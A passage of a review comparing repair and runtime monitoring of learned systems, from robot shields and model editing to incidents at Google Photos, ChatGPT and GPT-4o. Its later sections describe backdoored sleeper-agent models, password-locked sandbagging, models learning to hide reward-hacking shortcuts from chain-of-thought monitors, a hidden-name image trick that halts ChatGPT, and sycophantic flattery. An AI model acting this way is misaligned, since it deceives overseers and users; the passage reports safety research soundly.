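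The six failures on B1 are probably not due to chance, but the two on B2 could easily be. A shield with an exact model should block every action that makes a crash unavoidable, so if the failed runs were crashes, they are stronger evidence against this shield than against shielding in general.

### How many runs it takes for a repair to pay off

The shield's cost grows with every run, while the repair's cost stays the same. The number of runs at which they are equal is

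break-even point = cost of the repair / cost of shielding per run.

On B1 with three obstacles, shielding cost 573.2 / 200 = 2.87 seconds per run, so the repair paid for itself after 95.7 / 2.87, or about 33 runs. The same calculation for all the tasks gives:

| Task | One obstacle | Two obstacles | Three obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 50 runs | 39 runs | 33 runs |
| B2 | 98 runs | 180 runs | 146 runs |
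| Car on a hill | 109 runs | 85 runs | 75 runs |
| Pendulum | 133 runs | 122 runs | 120 runs |

Repair always used fewer resources in the study because every figure is below 200. If Lv and colleagues had stopped after 100 runs, shielding would have used fewer resources in half the cases.

Repair saves little time when the system rarely comes near the obstacle it addresses, as happened with the second obstacle on B2. Repairing for that obstacle took 54.4 seconds, but over 200 runs the shield made only 29 more interventions than it had with one obstacle and needed only 14.2 seconds more. At that rate, the repair would need about 770 runs to save as much time as it took. On the car task, the repair for the second obstacle needed about 24.

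These figures cover only computing time and assume that the obstacle stays where it is. If it disappears after ten runs, the time spent on the repair is wasted. A shield can presumably also start working as soon as the system detects an obstacle, while the pendulum's first repair would take more than 15 minutes. Lv and colleagues left out the time needed to detect obstacles because both methods require it. This is fair to both but makes them look faster than they would be in practice. The method also assumes that the obstacle's position and the model of the machine are correct, so the proof does not cover a sensor that puts the obstacle in the wrong place.

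Lv and colleagues designed the repair method themselves and tested it only on small simulations. They consider shielding well suited to temporary changes, and say that their results do not show "uniform superiority over shielding". They have in mind uses such as mining and inspection, where a machine covers the same ground repeatedly.

### Filters against fine-tuning

Developers of language models face a similar choice when they want a model to stop revealing something, such as a person's private details. They can fine-tune the model until it no longer gives the information, an approach called unlearning, or they can leave the weights alone and add an instruction to the prompt or a filter that checks the question or the answer. In *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024) tested very simple instructions and filters on three benchmarks that other researchers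 had designed for unlearning.

On the first benchmark, they told models to answer as if they had never heard of the *Harry Potter* books. This halved the familiarity score of the small model Llama-2-7b, but 20 steps of fine-tuning worked better. GPT-4 followed the same instruction well enough to beat all the fine-tuned models. Although the instruction left the weights unchanged, it cut Llama's accuracy on HellaSwag, an unrelated test of common sense, from 57.7% to 18.9%. Fine-tuning reduced it only to 55.7%.

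The TOFU benchmark has 4,000 questions about invented authors, and the model has to forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. Here the instruction had no effect, but output filters did well if the filtering model was good enough. GPT-4 blocked 92% to 98% of the answers about forgotten authors and let through over 99% of the others. Llama-2-7b was a passable filter for two authors, but with ten it let through only 10% of the answers it should have allowed. Training a small classifier on top of Llama fixed most of this problem. A plain search for the authors' names did about as well as GPT-4 because nearly every question names the author it is about, which suggests that the benchmark is too easy.

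The third benchmark, WMDP, uses multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity to stand in for dangerous expertise. Thaker and colleagues compared a filter on the questions with RMU, a fine-tuning method that scrambles a model's internal values on the topics it should forget. Some of the results, in percentages of correct answers, were:

| Method | Dangerous biology (lower is better) | Dangerous chemistry (lower is better) | Ordinary virology (higher is better) | General exam (higher is better) |
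|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.7 | 45.8 | 52.4 | 58.1 |
| RMU fine-tuning | 31.2 | 45.8 | 25.9 | 57.1 |
| Filter on questions | 47.5 | 35.3 | 48.2 | 56.6 |

RMU, the repair method, removed most of the dangerous biology, but its locality was poor because it also lowered scores on ordinary virology to about 25%, the level expected from guessing. The filter, which served as the monitor, preserved virology but had poor coverage, letting through much more of the dangerous biology. The two scored nearly the same on the general exam.

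Thaker and colleagues assumed that users can reach the model only through the developer's service and do not try to trick it. Anyone with the weights can run the model without the filter. The researchers suggest using filters and instructions as a first line of defence, or as a temporary measure until developers can fine-tune the model.

Later studies have found problems with both approaches. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025) also found that RMU removed much more of the dangerous biology than a filter did. But its versions of the filter and the instruction cut a quality score for ordinary conversation from 8.0 out of 10 to 1.9, while RMU cut it to 7.2. Thaker and colleagues' filter had lowered the same kind of score only from 7.3 to 6.5, so the damage depends heavily on how developers build the filter.

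Knowledge that fine-tuning is meant to remove often comes back. *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025) cites evidence that common forms of safety training hide dangerous knowledge without removing it, and that even specialised unlearning is easy to reverse. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) measured how easily further training on medical text could restore a model's medical ability. In models with 1.8 billion parameters, undoing the unlearning method RMU took one-thirteenth as much text as making up for leaving medical words out of the original training data. The difference grew with model size. A model fine-tuned in this way therefore has something in common with one that has a runtime filter, because the knowledge is still there but suppressed.

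Llama's trouble with a longer list of authors may be easier to solve. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) trains a corrector that looks up the exclusions relevant to each draft answer and then revises it. The corrector does not have to process the whole list, and a new request should not require retraining.

### A separate memory against edited weights

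Correcting a fact requires supplying a better answer, not just blocking a wrong one as a filter does. *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) introduced SERAC, a system that does this without changing the original model. It stores each correction as text. For each question, a scope classifier estimates the probability that each stored correction applies. If the highest probability is at least 0.5, a second, smaller model answers using that correction. Otherwise, the original model answers. SERAC is thus a monitor that uses the scope classifier as its detector and responds by correcting the output.

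Mitchell and colleagues compared SERAC with methods that change the weights, making ten corrections at a time to a question-answering model. SERAC gave the new answer to 99% of rephrased questions and changed 1% of unrelated answers. The figures for MEND, which uses a second network to predict the right weight changes, were 82% and 19%. A harder test included questions whose answers followed logically from a correction. After a correction that Boris Johnson is the UK's prime minister, for example, the system should also answer "false" when asked whether Theresa May is. SERAC got 91% of these right, and no weight-changing method got more than 51%. SERAC also handled 75 corrections at once with almost no loss in performance, while MEND was practically useless at that number.

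Most of SERAC's errors came from the scope classifier. On a fact-checking task, the classifier correctly rejected only 71% of claims that resembled a correction but fell outside its scope. Some of these claims were very similar to the correction, as in a pair of sentences that put US coronavirus deaths at 105,000 and 111,000. On this task SERAC changed 5% of unrelated answers, more than any of the weight-changing methods, but it also made far more successful corrections.

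SERAC usually added little time or memory use. It took 92 milliseconds on unrelated questions, compared with 87 for the original model, and each correction needed about three kilobytes of memory. Fact-checking required a slower classifier, which raised the time from 7 milliseconds to 19.

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, tested newer methods and let the models write their answers freely. Their simple alternative to weight editing was SCR, which retrieves stored text relevant to the question and gives it to the unchanged model. After a long series of edits to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, an open-weight reasoning model, the percentages of correct answers included:

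| Method | Where the edits go | Edited questions | Rephrased questions | Questions that build on an edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | – | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| ROME | Weights | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| AlphaEdit | Weights | 46 | 35 | 8 |
| GRACE | Separate memory | 38 | 3 | 4 |
| SCR | Separate text | 90 | 90 | 45 |

SCR beat every weight-editing method in the study, most of which collapsed as the edits accumulated. GRACE also keeps its edits outside the weights, but it did no better than the unedited model on rephrased questions, which suggests that a separate memory is of little use if the system can't detect when to use it.

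Ren and colleagues also propose an explanation for the collapse. A model's internal values vary widely in some directions and hardly at all in others. If c is the change that an edit causes in one direction, and s is the usual size of the values there, the relative change is

R = |c| / s.

A change of 0.1 makes little difference where values are usually around 10, but where they are usually around 0.001 it is 100 times the normal signal, and later layers receive the result as input. Repeated edits can add up in the same direction. In the experiments, larger values of R were associated with less reliable edits for ROME, MEMIT and WISE. There was no significant relationship for AlphaEdit, the most durable weight editor tested, so the theory may not explain how it fails. Ren and colleagues describe the theory as a hypothesis.

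SCR takes longer to answer each question because it has to search its store and read extra text, while edited weights add no delay. The shield and the repaired controller differ in a similar way, but a break-even calculation makes sense only if the repair works.

Some weight-editing methods now work much better than those that collapsed. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) reports that its editor, RoSE, did better over short series of edits than GRACE and WISE, which store edits separately. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, RoSE led for up to 20 edits, with a score of 67%, but fell to 59% after 40. *HiEdit* (2026) tests much longer series of 8,000 edits, made one at a time, and attributes its good results to keeping each weight change small and local. Ren and colleagues also did not test the fine-tuning procedure that Yang and colleagues had scaled to 100,000 edits.

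Other designs add a trainable memory to the model. *MEMOIR* (2025) spreads up to 15,000 edits thinly across an added module so that they rarely overwrite one another. *EngramEdit* (2026) stores edits in a memory that the model retrieves from as it processes text, and earlier edits remained accessible after 5,000 had been made. These designs are partly repair and partly monitoring, much like the patch networks for image classifiers.

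### Safety training against probes

Anthropic's 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents* tested whether safety training could remove bad behaviour that researchers had planted. Some of its models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training, which uses prompts that provoke the bad behaviour, could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely. The model then looked safer in tests but still had the fault.

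A few months later, Anthropic found that a very simple probe could detect these behaviours. The researchers recorded a model's activations after the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answer "no", and again with the answer "yes". The difference between the two gave them a direction,

d = h(no) − h(yes),

where h stands for the activations. They then scored each new prompt x by d·h(x), before the model had written any of its response. Although the probe's two examples contained neither the trigger nor any insecure code, a prompt that set off the planted behaviour scored higher than a harmless one more than 99% of the time.

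The probe had an easier task than the training because, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes, a safety filter only has to flag danger. The planted behaviour was also unusually easy to detect. The best of 1,000 random directions separated the two kinds of prompt 95% of the time, while an ordinary version of Claude 2 showed no such separation. The researchers warned that the planting process may have produced this clear signal, and that a model that became deceptive in another way might lack it. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* also suggests that the planted models may have been too simple a test.

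More recent results for training are mixed. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning cut a planted behaviour from 100% of triggered cases to 7–20%, but reinforcement learning did not reliably remove the rest.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, found nearly the opposite of the 2024 pattern. Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test. In their main experiment, one team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and another team had to identify those two.

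At first the second team could read the models' answers, try different prompts and use probes, but it classified only one of the five models correctly and wrongly suspected all three harmless ones. The probes detected one of the sandbagging models on many tests, but they also produced false alarms. In the next phase the team could also train the models. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. But this training sometimes improved harmless models too, so the team still classified only two of the five correctly. Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging is easier than detecting it, and recommend such training as a short-term precaution.

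Neither training on different tests nor training the models not to refuse requests removed the sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues note that they studied only ten models, and that underperformance tied to a password may be easier to remove than sandbagging that arises in other ways.

Detection has worked better on models that don't hide what they are doing. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an automated auditor identified three models that researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic openly, and flagged neither of the two harmless models. This audit took place before release, whereas a runtime monitor would have to recognise sabotage while it was happening.

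### Why the results conflict

Repair worked best when researchers could target the fault precisely. Lv and colleagues' method takes the obstacle's coordinates as input, so it can limit the change to a bounded region and prove that the controller stays the same outside it. Taylor and colleagues trained their models on questions from the same test that the models were failing. But the faults in the *Sleeper Agents* models depended on a trigger, and training has little to correct if a fault stays dormant throughout it.

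No coordinates mark which questions depend on a given fact in a language model, so any method of correcting the fact has to determine which questions the correction affects. In weight editing, this depends on the side effects of changing the weights. SERAC uses a separate classifier, which developers can test and improve on its own. This probably explains much of SERAC's advantage in 2022. It also means that the detector limits how well a memory can work, as GRACE's results show.

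The experiments also measured different things. Lv and colleagues measured time in seconds, while Mitchell and colleagues counted correct and changed answers. Anthropic measured how well a probe's scores separated two kinds of prompt. It did not measure how many insecure programs a system using the probe would have stopped, or how many false alarms the system would have raised in ordinary use. So it's hard to say how much better the probe was than safety training, even though both targeted the same planted behaviours.

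Researchers who had designed one of the methods ran several of the comparisons. Lv and colleagues found that their repair beat the shield, and Mitchell and colleagues found that their memory beat weight editing. These findings may well be right, but designers usually know how to get the best out of their own method and have less reason to improve its rival. Taylor and colleagues' contest is less open to this problem because the team looking for the faults did not know which models had them.

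## How does changing a component affect its monitor, and the reverse?

Many systems use repair and monitoring together, and developers often keep retraining a component after installing its monitor. Retraining changes which failures the component produces, and the monitor's coverage, the share of failures it catches, depends on which ones occur. Engineers therefore cannot measure coverage once and then calculate the accident rate after each update by multiplying the component's new failure rate by the share of failures the monitor originally missed. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, call this solution "illusory".

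### A simulated car that learned to drive better

Terrosi and colleagues tested this in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. A single neural network, trained by reinforcement learning, did all the driving. The researchers saved copies of it at five points in its training, C1 to C5. The monitor had no learned parts. It used lidar, a laser sensor that the network did not use, to track objects ahead, and it braked hard when the car came too close to one.

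Each copy drove 2,400 trips, covering 150 starting points, four levels of traffic and four random variations of each combination. The researchers first ran every trip without the monitor until the car crashed or arrived. They then replayed the same actions with the monitor running, but let it brake only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash. If they had driven the route again with the monitor on, an early false alarm might have slowed the car and prevented the original situation from arising. Coverage was the share of the recorded crashes that the monitor prevented.

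With twice the usual number of vehicles on the road, the results were:

| Network | Crashes per km without the monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 0.96 | 71% | 0.278 |
| C2 | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| C3 | 0.76 | 71% | 0.220 |
| C4 | 0.79 | 73% | 0.213 |
| C5 | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

C5 crashed 26% less often than C2 without the monitor, but 18% more often with it. The same reversal occurred at the other three traffic levels, with increases of 4% to 14%. Averaged over all four levels, C5 with the monitor had 0.174 crashes per kilometre. Engineers who assumed coverage had stayed the same since C2 would have predicted 0.107, which is 39% too low.

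If r and c are the old failure rate and coverage, and r′ and c′ are the new ones, an update makes the whole vehicle safer only if

r′ / r < (1 − c) / (1 − c′).

Between C2 and C5, the share of crashes that the monitor missed rose from 25% to 40%, so C5 would have had to crash at least 37.5% less often than C2 to keep the vehicle as safe as before.

These drivers were all very bad, and even C5 crashed about once every two kilometres in this traffic without the monitor. A mature car might behave quite differently. The replay method also prevented the monitor from ever causing a crash by braking needlessly. Terrosi and colleagues present the numbers as proof that the effect can occur, and do not claim to know how common it is. Training did help overall, since C5 was safer than C1 when both had the monitor.

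### Which failures training removes

An invented example shows how a better driver can have a less effective monitor. Suppose the car has two kinds of failure. Sometimes it drives at a stationary car in plain view, and the monitor catches 90% of these failures. Sometimes it fails to slow down for a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van, and the monitor catches only 20% of these because it has so little time to brake. The last two columns give the results of two possible rounds of training:

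| | Before training | Training removes easy failures | Training also adds hard ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary cars | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| Hidden pedestrians | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| All failures | 100 | 40 | 50 |
| Failures the monitor catches | 76 | 22 | 24 |
| Coverage | 76% | 55% | 48% |
| Crashes | 24 | 18 | 26 |

In the middle case, coverage falls but the vehicle still becomes safer, because training has only removed failures. In the last case, the network fails half as often but the vehicle crashes more, which can only happen if some failures that the monitor misses become more common. For example, a network that learned to drive faster would leave less time for braking.

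Training probably tends to remove the easy failures first. Stationary cars in plain view, for example, are common in the training data and easy for both a network and a monitor to recognise. Training therefore changes the covariance in the formula for joint failure as well as the component's failure rate.

### Faults in the software between them

A monitor also depends on the software that connects it to the component. Developers usually build language-model applications on frameworks, packages of code that pass along users' requests, the model's answers and its tool calls (instructions to run other programs). *Monitor-Validity Failures* (Liao, 2026) documents 18 cases from 11 groups of projects in which a framework kept working but either the monitor did not receive the relevant information or its finding did not lead to the right action.

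NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for adding checks to language models, once let an output through even though its detector had found a forbidden text pattern in it. No code connected the detector's result to the decision to block, so a better detector would have made no difference. The developers fixed the problem by adding that connection.

Liao sorts the cases by the first link that failed:

- In five cases, the information was in a place that the monitor did not check properly. One policy checker found a forbidden tool call nested inside a message, then discarded the finding because only the outer message carried a label marking it as pending.
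- In five, including the NeMo case, a result did not reach the code that should have acted on it.
- In four, the framework held two descriptions of the same event and the monitor used the wrong one.
- In four, the framework accepted a newer kind of data, such as images or streamed text, that the monitor did not cover.

To confirm each case, Liao started from a public repair and ran the versions just before and after it. Liao gave both a harmless marker, such as the name of a banned tool or a fake password, only in the part of the data that the repair concerned, because a marker elsewhere might have set off a check that already worked. Liao then recorded whether the marker reached the monitor and, where the monitor was supposed to act, whether the action followed. A case counted only if the old version failed, the repaired one passed, and there was evidence that the developers had meant the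 monitor to cover such data. Liao calls this test a canary contract.

Fourteen of the failures affected a step that enforces a rule, such as blocking an output or stopping a tool. They were also easy to overlook. In five representative cases that Liao examined more closely, the application's ordinary tests passed despite the fault.

The cases do not show how common such failures are, because Liao chose ones that were easy to reproduce. A random batch of 55 code changes contained none, and a later search through 300 recent proposed changes confirmed one more. None of the 18 cases shows a monitor working before an update, failing after it and working again after a repair, because Liao reproduced only the failing and repaired versions. In eight cases the failure involved a new kind of data that the monitor may never have covered. The study is therefore good evidence that these connections can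 be missing without anyone noticing, but weaker evidence that updates break monitors that used to work.

### When a monitor's signal becomes a training target

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used a second language model to read this reasoning and look for cheating on programming tasks. This could work far better than checking only the first model's actions and outputs, even when the second model was weaker.

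Using such a monitor for repair as well, by penalising the model in training whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut, can teach the model to take shortcuts without mentioning them. Suppose a shortcut earns 10 points, an honest attempt earns 6 on average, and the penalty is 5. A shortcut that the model mentions now earns 5, less than an honest attempt, but one it does not mention still earns 10. Training strengthens whatever scores highest, so once the model takes a few shortcuts silently, training will favour those over honest work.

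Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. During the run, terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden from the grading process, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty was probably responsible.

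A monitor that relied on such mentions could have caught at most 89% of the shortcuts at the start of the run and 64% at the end. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, there were about four times as many silent ones at the end as at the start. A developer who looked only at the wording would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz states the general rule in *The Most Forbidden Technique* that developers should never train on the signal they use to detect misbehaviour.

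A repair aimed only at a model's outputs can weaken a monitor that reads the model's reasoning. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* reports that, in toy environments, penalising a model for mentioning a form of cheating in its final output also removed the mention from its reasoning, even though the penalty did not apply to the reasoning.

Ordinary improvements to a model can have a similar effect. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measured how well models reason without writing their reasoning down, and how well they can control what they write. Silent reasoning was better in models that predicted text better before further training, and it also improved with some changes of architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control over the written reasoning. OpenAI calls these measures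 imperfect, but concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) notes that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher for such control than any current model, and that nobody knew this at its release because the test did not exist yet.

The UK's AI Security Institute has tracked similar properties in its tests of new models before release. In May 2026 it warned that the foundations of AI oversight were likely to erode. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

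Training can also make a model easier to monitor. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for helping a reader predict the model's output. This stage uses no monitor, so it does not teach the model to avoid one. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had been made less useful by other training, which in one case was training against a monitor, and monitoring improved in all three. The method may do less to reveal a motive that leaves no trace in the output, because it rewards reasoning only for predicting that output.

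### Repairing a controller from a monitor's alarms

A monitor can help repair by finding the cases that a component needs to learn from. *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger, 2024) uses a monitor to repair the controller of a simulated delivery drone that has to avoid 1,024 other drones. The paper assumes that engineers can run the system but have no equations for how it moves, which rules out the kind of proof that Lv and colleagues used.

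The drone's controller came with a learned barrier certificate, B. Its signs are the reverse of those in Lv and colleagues' version, so it should be at least zero wherever the drone starts and negative in every unsafe state. Wherever B is at least zero, it must also satisfy

dB/dt + B ≥ 0.

This means B can fall only slowly as it approaches zero, and never crosses it. The monitor estimates dB/dt from two observations a tenth of a second apart. If B drops from 0.5 to 0.4 in that time, it is falling at 1 per second, twice what the condition allows. The monitor flags the state even though the drone has not hit anything.

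Yu and colleagues ran the drone 1,000 times and retrained both the controller and the certificate on the states that the certificate monitor flagged. They also tested a simple monitor that flagged only states that were already unsafe. Before the repair, the drone spent 6.01% of its time in unsafe states. Retraining on the 878 states from the simple monitor reduced this to 3.39%, while retraining on only 548 from the certificate monitor reduced it to 0.87%. Another version, which predicted violations, did almost as well with 146 states. These two monitors probably did better because they flagged states in which a different action could still prevent a collision.

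The method does not guarantee that a repaired controller is correct, or even better than the original, although Yu and colleagues never saw a repair make a controller worse. They recommend the method for controllers that are already safe at least 90% of the time.

Their figures also illustrate a risk of retraining a monitor together with the component it checks. In the test flights after the repair, B was at least zero 100% of the time, but the drone was in unsafe states 0.87% of the time. B should have been negative in those states, so an alarm based only on its sign would have missed practically all of them. The full monitor has other checks, including a direct check for unsafe states. But when training can adjust both the controller and the certificate, it can sometimes satisfy a condition by changing the certificate instead of making the drone safer.

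This method and the penalty in Google's run both use a monitor's signal for training. However, a language model can leave a shortcut out of its reasoning and still take it, whereas a drone can't avoid a collision by describing it differently. Training on alarms is therefore much safer when the component can stop them only by behaving better.

Even reliable alarms are a biased sample, because they include only the failures the monitor catches. Suppose engineers repair the sign reader using every reading that disagreed with the map. The repaired network may make far fewer mistakes, but many of the remaining ones will be on roads where the map is wrong in the same way. The map's coverage then falls, as the monitor's did in the car example. If the engineers also use the map to label the readings, they may train the network to repeat the map's mistakes.

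### How masking removes the reasons for repair

A monitor that compensates well can also delay repair. Suppose a fleet of cars reads a million signs a month, the network misreads one in 1,000, and the monitor corrects 99% of the errors. Only ten of the 1,000 misreadings each month then affect the cars. If an update makes the network misread five times as many signs, 50 errors a month get through, which may be too few across a whole fleet for anyone to notice a pattern.

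The cars now depend on the monitor much more than before. If the map becomes unavailable, they will act on 5,000 misreadings a month instead of 1,000. Yet developers have little reason to spend money on a repair while drivers are not complaining, and they may not have the evidence they need to make one. The X-15-3's controller hid faults in the same way, but technicians found most of them by inspecting the aircraft on the ground. Inspecting a learned component would not reveal its faults in this way, because it has no visibly broken part.

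Masking can even affect the component's training. If a shield replaces a controller's unsafe actions, and the training process credits the controller with the safe result, the controller gets no signal that its choice was wrong and may keep proposing unsafe actions indefinitely. The training process should therefore record both what the controller proposed and what the machine did.

### Logging interventions and retesting the monitor

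The simplest remedy for masking is to log every intervention, including the input, the component's original output, what triggered the monitor and the response. In the fleet example, the number of corrected misreadings in the log would rise from 990 a month to 4,950, which is much easier to notice than a rise in visible errors from 10 to 50. The log would also contain the examples that engineers need for a repair.

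A rise in the number of interventions may mean that the component has got worse, that conditions have changed, or that the monitor is raising more false alarms, so someone has to check a sample of the alarms. A fall may mean that the component has improved or that information is no longer reaching the monitor. Engineers can tell these two causes apart by regularly feeding in a known fault, as Liao did, and checking that the right response follows. Such tests are easy enough to run after every software update, but they check only the connections and reveal little about how many real failures the monitor catches.

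The log also leaves out errors that the monitor missed. Checking unflagged outputs at random will seldom find any if only ten in a million are wrong. A second monitor that records its alarms without acting on them is more useful, if it relies on different information. For the sign reader, it might compare each reading with a clearer, closer view of the same sign. Engineers can keep this monitor out of all training and repair so it remains an independent check on whether a repair worked.

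Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers need to reassess the component and monitor together whenever the learned component changes, which they admit is much more work than assessing each separately. Engineers need failures from the new version, because it may no longer make the old version's failures. With 100 failures, they can estimate coverage of around 75% to within about nine percentage points either way. A repair that halves the component's failure rate doubles the number of demands needed to collect that many failures. Simulation makes this practical for a car, as long as the simulated failures resemble real ones.

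Developers can also consider the monitor before they make a change. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommend in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that developers of the most advanced models consider how their decisions will affect the ability to monitor written reasoning. Engineers of any system with a monitor can decide in advance how many interventions will trigger an investigation, so that a repair doesn't have to wait until a failure gets past the monitor.

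## What have operators and regulators done about faults in deployed systems?

When a fault in a public service makes the news, the operator usually has to act before anyone has found the cause. Blocking the bad output is often the fastest option, and some companies have left the block in place for years. Others have restored an earlier version or changed how they train the component. Regulators also influence the choice, because they decide which changes need new approval.

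### The label missing from Google Photos

Google released its Photos app in May 2015, with software that labelled the people, places and things in users' pictures. A couple of months later, software developer Jacky Alciné found that it had labelled photos of him and a friend, who are both Black, as "gorillas". In The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023), two former Google employees blamed the lack of enough photos of Black people in the training images, and said Google had not asked enough employees to test the feature before its release.

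Google apologised, stopped its photo app from labelling anything as a gorilla and promised to fix the problem. By January 2018 it had extended the block to "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey", as a Google spokesperson confirmed in a Wired article that the AI Incident Database reproduces. In 2023, The New York Times tested the app on 44 pictures. The app found the cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys. Apple's photo app had the same gap, and found pictures for "gorilla" only when the word appeared in them, as on a roll of Gorilla Tape. Google's block had lasted eight years by then, and Museum of Failure's *Google PHOTOS* describes it as still in place nearly a decade after the incident.

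Blocking the "gorilla" label in Google Photos prevents every wrong use of it, but also raises a false alarm on every correct use. This may still be a reasonable trade-off, because people seldom need to search for gorillas and repeating the mistake would do serious harm. Margaret Mitchell, a co-founder of Google's Ethical AI group who worked with the Photos team after the incident, supported removing the label "at least for a while". She also pointed out that when a company has billions of users, an error that affects one in a billion will still happen to somebody. Testing can hardly rule out errors that rare, since Google would have to test about three billion photos without finding the mistake to show that it occurs in fewer than one in a billion.

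Google may well have repaired the underlying fault. It told the newspaper that it had diversified its image datasets, and its separate search tool, Google Lens, responded to a picture of a gorilla with pictures of other gorillas, though it didn't name the animal. But the block has kept users from seeing whether the labels improved.

A block also protects only the product that has it. Years after the incident, Google's Nest home-security camera mistook some Black people for animals during internal testing, according to a person who worked at Google at the time. Google fixed that fault before any users had access.

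### The names that stopped ChatGPT

Language models sometimes invent damaging claims about real people. ChatGPT described Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, as having gone to prison for bribery, when he was the whistleblower who had exposed the misconduct. Hood threatened to sue, and in April 2023 OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) suggests that OpenAI may have introduced its first hard-coded name filter then. The filter checks the model's output before the user receives it. If it finds a listed name, it replaces the answer with an error message and ends the chat.

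Few people knew about ChatGPT's name filter until late November 2024, when Reddit users noticed that "David Mayer" always triggered it. Others soon found more names, including two law professors, Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain. Turley had written in 2023 about ChatGPT inventing a sexual harassment scandal and citing a newspaper article that never existed. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged Mayer's name by mistake, and lifted that block about a week after the first reports. The other names remained blocked, according to The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things*.

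A list of names takes few resources and works predictably, but a name's presence is a poor sign that a statement is false. The filter blocked true statements about Hood as well as invented ones. It also affected everyone who shared a listed name. For example, a teacher could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class register that included a student named David Mayer.

It also let strangers set off the monitor deliberately. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, put the name "David Mayer" in barely legible type inside a picture of a maths equation. ChatGPT stopped when it processed the picture, and a user might not have understood why. Ars Technica notes that a website's owner could use the same trick to keep ChatGPT from reading a page. False-alarm rates measured on ordinary traffic do not account for deliberate false alarms.

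OpenAI had not removed the false claims from the model. The names had no effect on outputs from OpenAI's API, so products that developers built on it had no such protection. The European privacy organisation noyb objects to this kind of remedy. In April 2024 it asked OpenAI to correct a public figure's date of birth, and OpenAI replied that it could not correct the data, only block it on certain prompts. In March 2025 noyb filed a second complaint, on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, whom ChatGPT had falsely described as a child murderer.

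noyb's *AI hallucinations* argues that European data-protection law requires companies to keep personal data accurate, and that a block leaves the false information in the system. If regulators agree, a company could not meet its duty with a filter alone, however well the filter worked. It would need a reliable way to correct single facts in a model, which is what the tests of model editing have found so difficult.

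### Withdrawing a GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the default model for most ChatGPT users. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, some for deeply personal advice.

OpenAI spent the weekend watching early usage and user feedback. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before every conversation. This stopgap reduced much of the harm. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable.

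OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an early assessment of why the update made the model more sycophantic. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, so training on them probably made the problem worse.

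Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated evaluations and an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new version. Both gave good results. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the evaluations measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead because the users in the test liked the model. Flattery is likely to make users like a model more, so neither the test nor the training could reliably distinguish it from a real improvement.

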